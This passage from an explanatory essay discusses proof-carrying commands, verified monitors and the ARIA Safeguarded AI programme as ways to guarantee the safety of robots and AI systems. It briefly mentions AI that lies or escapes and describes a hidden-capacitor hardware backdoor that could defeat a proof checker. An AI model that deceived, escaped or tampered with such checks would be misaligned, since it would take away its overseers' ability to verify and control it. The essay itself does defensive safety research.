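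Finding a proof can be very hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes time proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of about 300 lines for the proof language Metamath, which can handle any proof in standard mathematics. They also note that splitting a theorem into parts makes the search easier. If a proof requires 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about a trillion combinations to try, but two separate proofs of 20 choices each require only about two million in total.

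A short proof can cover infinitely many futures. Suppose a robot arm slides along a rail towards a wall at position X. Its position is x, its speed is v, and its brake slows it by at least b, though the exact rate may vary from moment to moment. The sender supplies the formula

`B = x + v²/(2b)`

which is the furthest point at which the arm could stop if it braked now. The device then checks three facts:

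- B is at most X at the start.
- If the arm were beyond the wall, B would be greater than X.
- While the arm brakes, B never increases. If the actual braking rate is b′, B changes at the rate v(1 − b′/b), which is never positive because b′ is at least b.

Together they show that an arm that starts braking now never hits the wall, however the braking rate varies. Such a formula is called a certificate. For an arm with many joints, finding one may take a long search. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates for systems where nobody could write one by hand. A small, trusted checker would then verify each certificate.

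### What a proof adds to a monitor

"No command takes effect without a valid proof" is a safety property of commands, and the device can enforce it just by blocking commands, as the security automaton for the pump's dose limits does. The proof covers every future that the model allows, while a monitor without a model can check only the trace so far. The device doesn't have to calculate the recoverable set, because the sender has already shown that the command keeps the machine inside it. The proof can also establish a liveness property, such as the robot's return to its charger, if the model supports it.

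A safe command may lack a proof because the sender ran out of time or the model is too coarse. The device still needs a default command for these cases, and stopping may not be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving car, whose controller can't simply be switched off. They want a trusted backup controller that can bring the machine to a safe state.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable protection against a powerful adversary. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a capable adversary may find a way to do so.

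The argument is weaker for a physical machine. A cautious mathematical model includes behaviour that the real machine never shows, so the violation may exist only in the model. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. And if the model leaves out something that matters, a command with a valid proof can still cause an accident.

The hardware must also be trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction slowly charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. They say researchers still need to develop sensors with provably valid readings and formal models of tamper detection.

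### "Move the arm to this position"

In an invented example, a robot arm in a workshop receives a command to move its gripper half a metre in one second and stop. The arm must never come within 20 cm of a person while it is moving. A sensor reports that the nearest person is 3 m from the gripper.

Let r be the reading, ε the largest sensor error, α the age of the reading, w the fastest that a person can approach, T the duration of the movement, s the distance the gripper travels and m the required gap. The command is safe if

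`r − ε − w(α + T) − s ≥ m`

With an error of up to 10 cm, a reading 0.1 seconds old and people who approach at no more than 2 m/s, the left side is 20 cm, which is just enough. The proof depends on the premises in this table.

| Premise | Can the device check it? |
|---|---|
| Every step of the proof is valid | Yes |
| The proof is about this command and the device's own requirement | Yes, by deriving the formula itself |
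| The proof uses the approved model | Yes, by comparing it with a stored copy |
| The reading came from the approved sensor within the last 0.1 seconds | Yes, with a digital signature and accurate clocks |
| The arm will follow the planned path and stop on time | Partly, from its joint sensors once it moves |
| The reading is within 10 cm of the truth | No, though a second sensor may reveal an error |
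| The sensor has detected everyone nearby | No |
| Nobody approaches faster than 2 m/s | Not in advance |
| The gripper holds nothing that sticks out | Only with another sensor |
| A 20 cm gap is enough to prevent harm | No |

The device can fully check the proof and the origin of its data, but it cannot verify most of the premises about the workshop. If somebody runs towards the arm at 2.5 m/s, the left side of the inequality becomes −35 cm, so the arm may hit them even though every line of the proof is correct. A signature identifies the sensor that sent a reading but does not guarantee that the reading is true, as in the example of the two tanks with faulty level sensors.

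Searching for a proof also takes time. If it takes half a second, the reading is 0.6 seconds old when the arm starts, and a person may have come a metre closer. The inequality then fails, so the sender cannot produce a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a computer could record which proofs it has already checked. That works for a program that runs many times, but not for a command whose proof depends on a fresh reading.

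An engineer can avoid the delay by proving once that every command satisfying the inequality is safe. The device then only has to check the inequality, as the proof-derived monitors for robots and cars do. A separate proof for each command is worthwhile when no simple inequality is good enough. For example, when an arm with seven joints has to reach around furniture, a general rule might forbid the whole movement, while a proof for one specific path could show that it is safe.

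Each proof can be short if it covers only the next movement and a safe stop. Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a similar version of the Simplex design, which Auto GCAS resembles. In that version, the proof only has to show that, over at least the next two time steps, the backup controller could still recover the machine.

### Requirements about many traces

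Every property discussed so far is one that a single trace either satisfies or violates. Some requirements, called hyperproperties, depend on comparing traces or counting how often something happens among them, so no single trace can satisfy or violate them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow hyperproperties in a safety specification.

Information flow is an example. Suppose a robot carries drugs through a hospital, and nobody who watches its route should be able to work out which drug it has. It turns left while carrying morphine. Whether that reveals anything depends on what the robot would have done with a different drug:

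| | Carrying morphine | Carrying saline |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Turns left | Turns left |
| Robot B | Turns left | Turns right |

Robot A keeps the secret and Robot B reveals it, but the trace "morphine, left" is the same for both. If T is the set of all traces a robot can produce, the requirement is

`∀σ, σ′ ∈ T: same public inputs in σ and σ′ ⇒ same visible movements`

A monitor that compares many recorded trips could find two that violate this requirement, but it could never confirm that no such pair exists, because it has not observed every possible trip. An engineer can prove that none exists in a model by running two copies of the robot's program side by side, with the same public inputs but different drugs, and showing that their movements never differ. The requirement on pairs of traces then becomes an ordinary safety property of the combined program.

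An enforcer can also guarantee a stricter property of single traces, such as "always take the same route at the same speed". That keeps the drug secret, but some trips take longer than necessary.

A limit on the failure rate is another requirement that cannot be checked from one trace. Suppose the arm must hit people less often than once in ten million hours, which is about 1,140 years. An arm that meets this limit could still hit someone on its first day, and one that doesn't could run for ten years without an accident.

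Testing many machines gives statistical evidence, but it takes a long time. If the true accident rate is λ per hour, the chance of no accident in t hours is `e^(−λt)`. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one accident in ten million hours, engineers need about 30 million accident-free hours. That would take a thousand arms nearly three and a half years of continuous operation.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles of safe driving would show that a car's failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. That evidence is fairly weak, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. They also warn that the result may no longer apply if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars.

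A model can give a stronger result by combining the failure rates of separate parts, but the proof then depends on the assumption that the parts fail independently. If two sensors each miss a person once in 10,000 approaches, and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million approaches. If fog blinds both sensors on one approach in 100,000, the pair misses people at least a thousand times as often.

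Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a requirement proved from the model holds in reality with probability at least

`(1 − ε)^n`

Suppose the arm's model makes one prediction a second and is wrong at most once in a million predictions. The guaranteed chance of getting through an hour without an accident is then 99.64%. That allows an accident about every 278 hours, 36,000 times more often than the requirement permits. The real rate may be much lower, because most modelling errors don't cause accidents. But this formula alone can prove the required rate only if ε is below about 3 in 100 billion. Testing the model directly to that standard would take as long as testing the arm.

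### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that, in the near future, proofs of this kind would not give strong guarantees about the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes several of Dickson's objections and answers them. The most basic is that a proof applies to a model, which is always a simplified and uncertain description of reality. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain errors in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail.

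Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model in which a temperature is only required to stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Such a model is a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps more. This reply also applies to Dickson's objection that a model needs complete data about the starting conditions, because a range of possible values may be enough.

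For example, the workshop arm's model allows for any movement by a person at up to 2 m/s, so nobody has to predict what the person will do. If that limit is too low, an engineer can raise it to 10 m/s, but the arm will then stop more often.

The approach is much harder to apply to DNA. A model in which every unfamiliar sequence might be harmful is sound, but a synthesiser that relied on it would refuse all new research. A less restrictive synthesiser would need predictions of which new sequences are harmless. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that making such predictions would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Ammann's essay asks how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

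Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers approximated the rubber on the bat with three extra springs, and the robot won matches against some human players. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified a limit on the approximation's error. The example is good evidence that simple models can be useful, but weaker evidence that engineers can prove them sound.

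Dickson also objected that the proponents expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the 2024 paper does not rely on such proofs, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. His reply describes that paper fairly, but Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

Another objection is that the guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann replies that a short guarantee can still be useful if the machine goes into a safe mode whenever nobody has verified its next actions. This works for the arm, which can stop after each movement. It doesn't help with a DNA synthesiser that has already made a dangerous virus, because stopping the machine doesn't undo the harm.

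### What cheaper proofs have changed

AI has helped with the mathematics, though Dickson doubted that it would help soon enough. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that one AI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath collection in 2020 and that another proved 82.6% in 2022. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, so finding a proof is much less of an obstacle than it was when Dickson wrote.

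Safeguarded AI, the British research programme, also changed course because of AI progress. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, started it with Dalrymple as director and a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple hoped to give AI systems the kind of safety assurances that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation (ARIA, 2024). In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

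In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs.

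ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority, though existing physical projects could continue to their planned end. As of December 2026, the programme's web page lists eight new projects sharing £22 million. They will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices.

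The agency attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change doesn't show that modelling the physical world had failed. But it does postpone the work that would have tested Dickson's main objection most directly. Ammann still lists medical devices, water treatment and robots working near people among possible later applications.

Software is a good place to start because its world model is simpler. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is strong evidence that proofs can keep attackers out of a flight computer, though it doesn't show that the helicopter will never hit a hill.

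When proofs take less effort to produce, some physical guarantees become more practical. An engineer can redo a proof after every software update, use a more detailed model, or search for a proof about one particular movement instead of relying on a cautious general rule. The engineer can also more easily work out what a set of assumptions implies, which may reveal that one is missing. But faster proof search can't replace measuring how quickly people walk, detecting a person the sensor has missed, or deciding how large a gap is safe. As Ammann acknowledges in a 2026 plan, when AI does more of the proving, people have to place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions.

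Dickson also objects that a customer may be unable to tell whether a proof describes the machine they bought. The 2026 plan treats this as an open problem too. Digital signatures and tamper detection can help show that nobody has changed the machine since it left the factory, but not that its brakes still work as well as the proof assumes.
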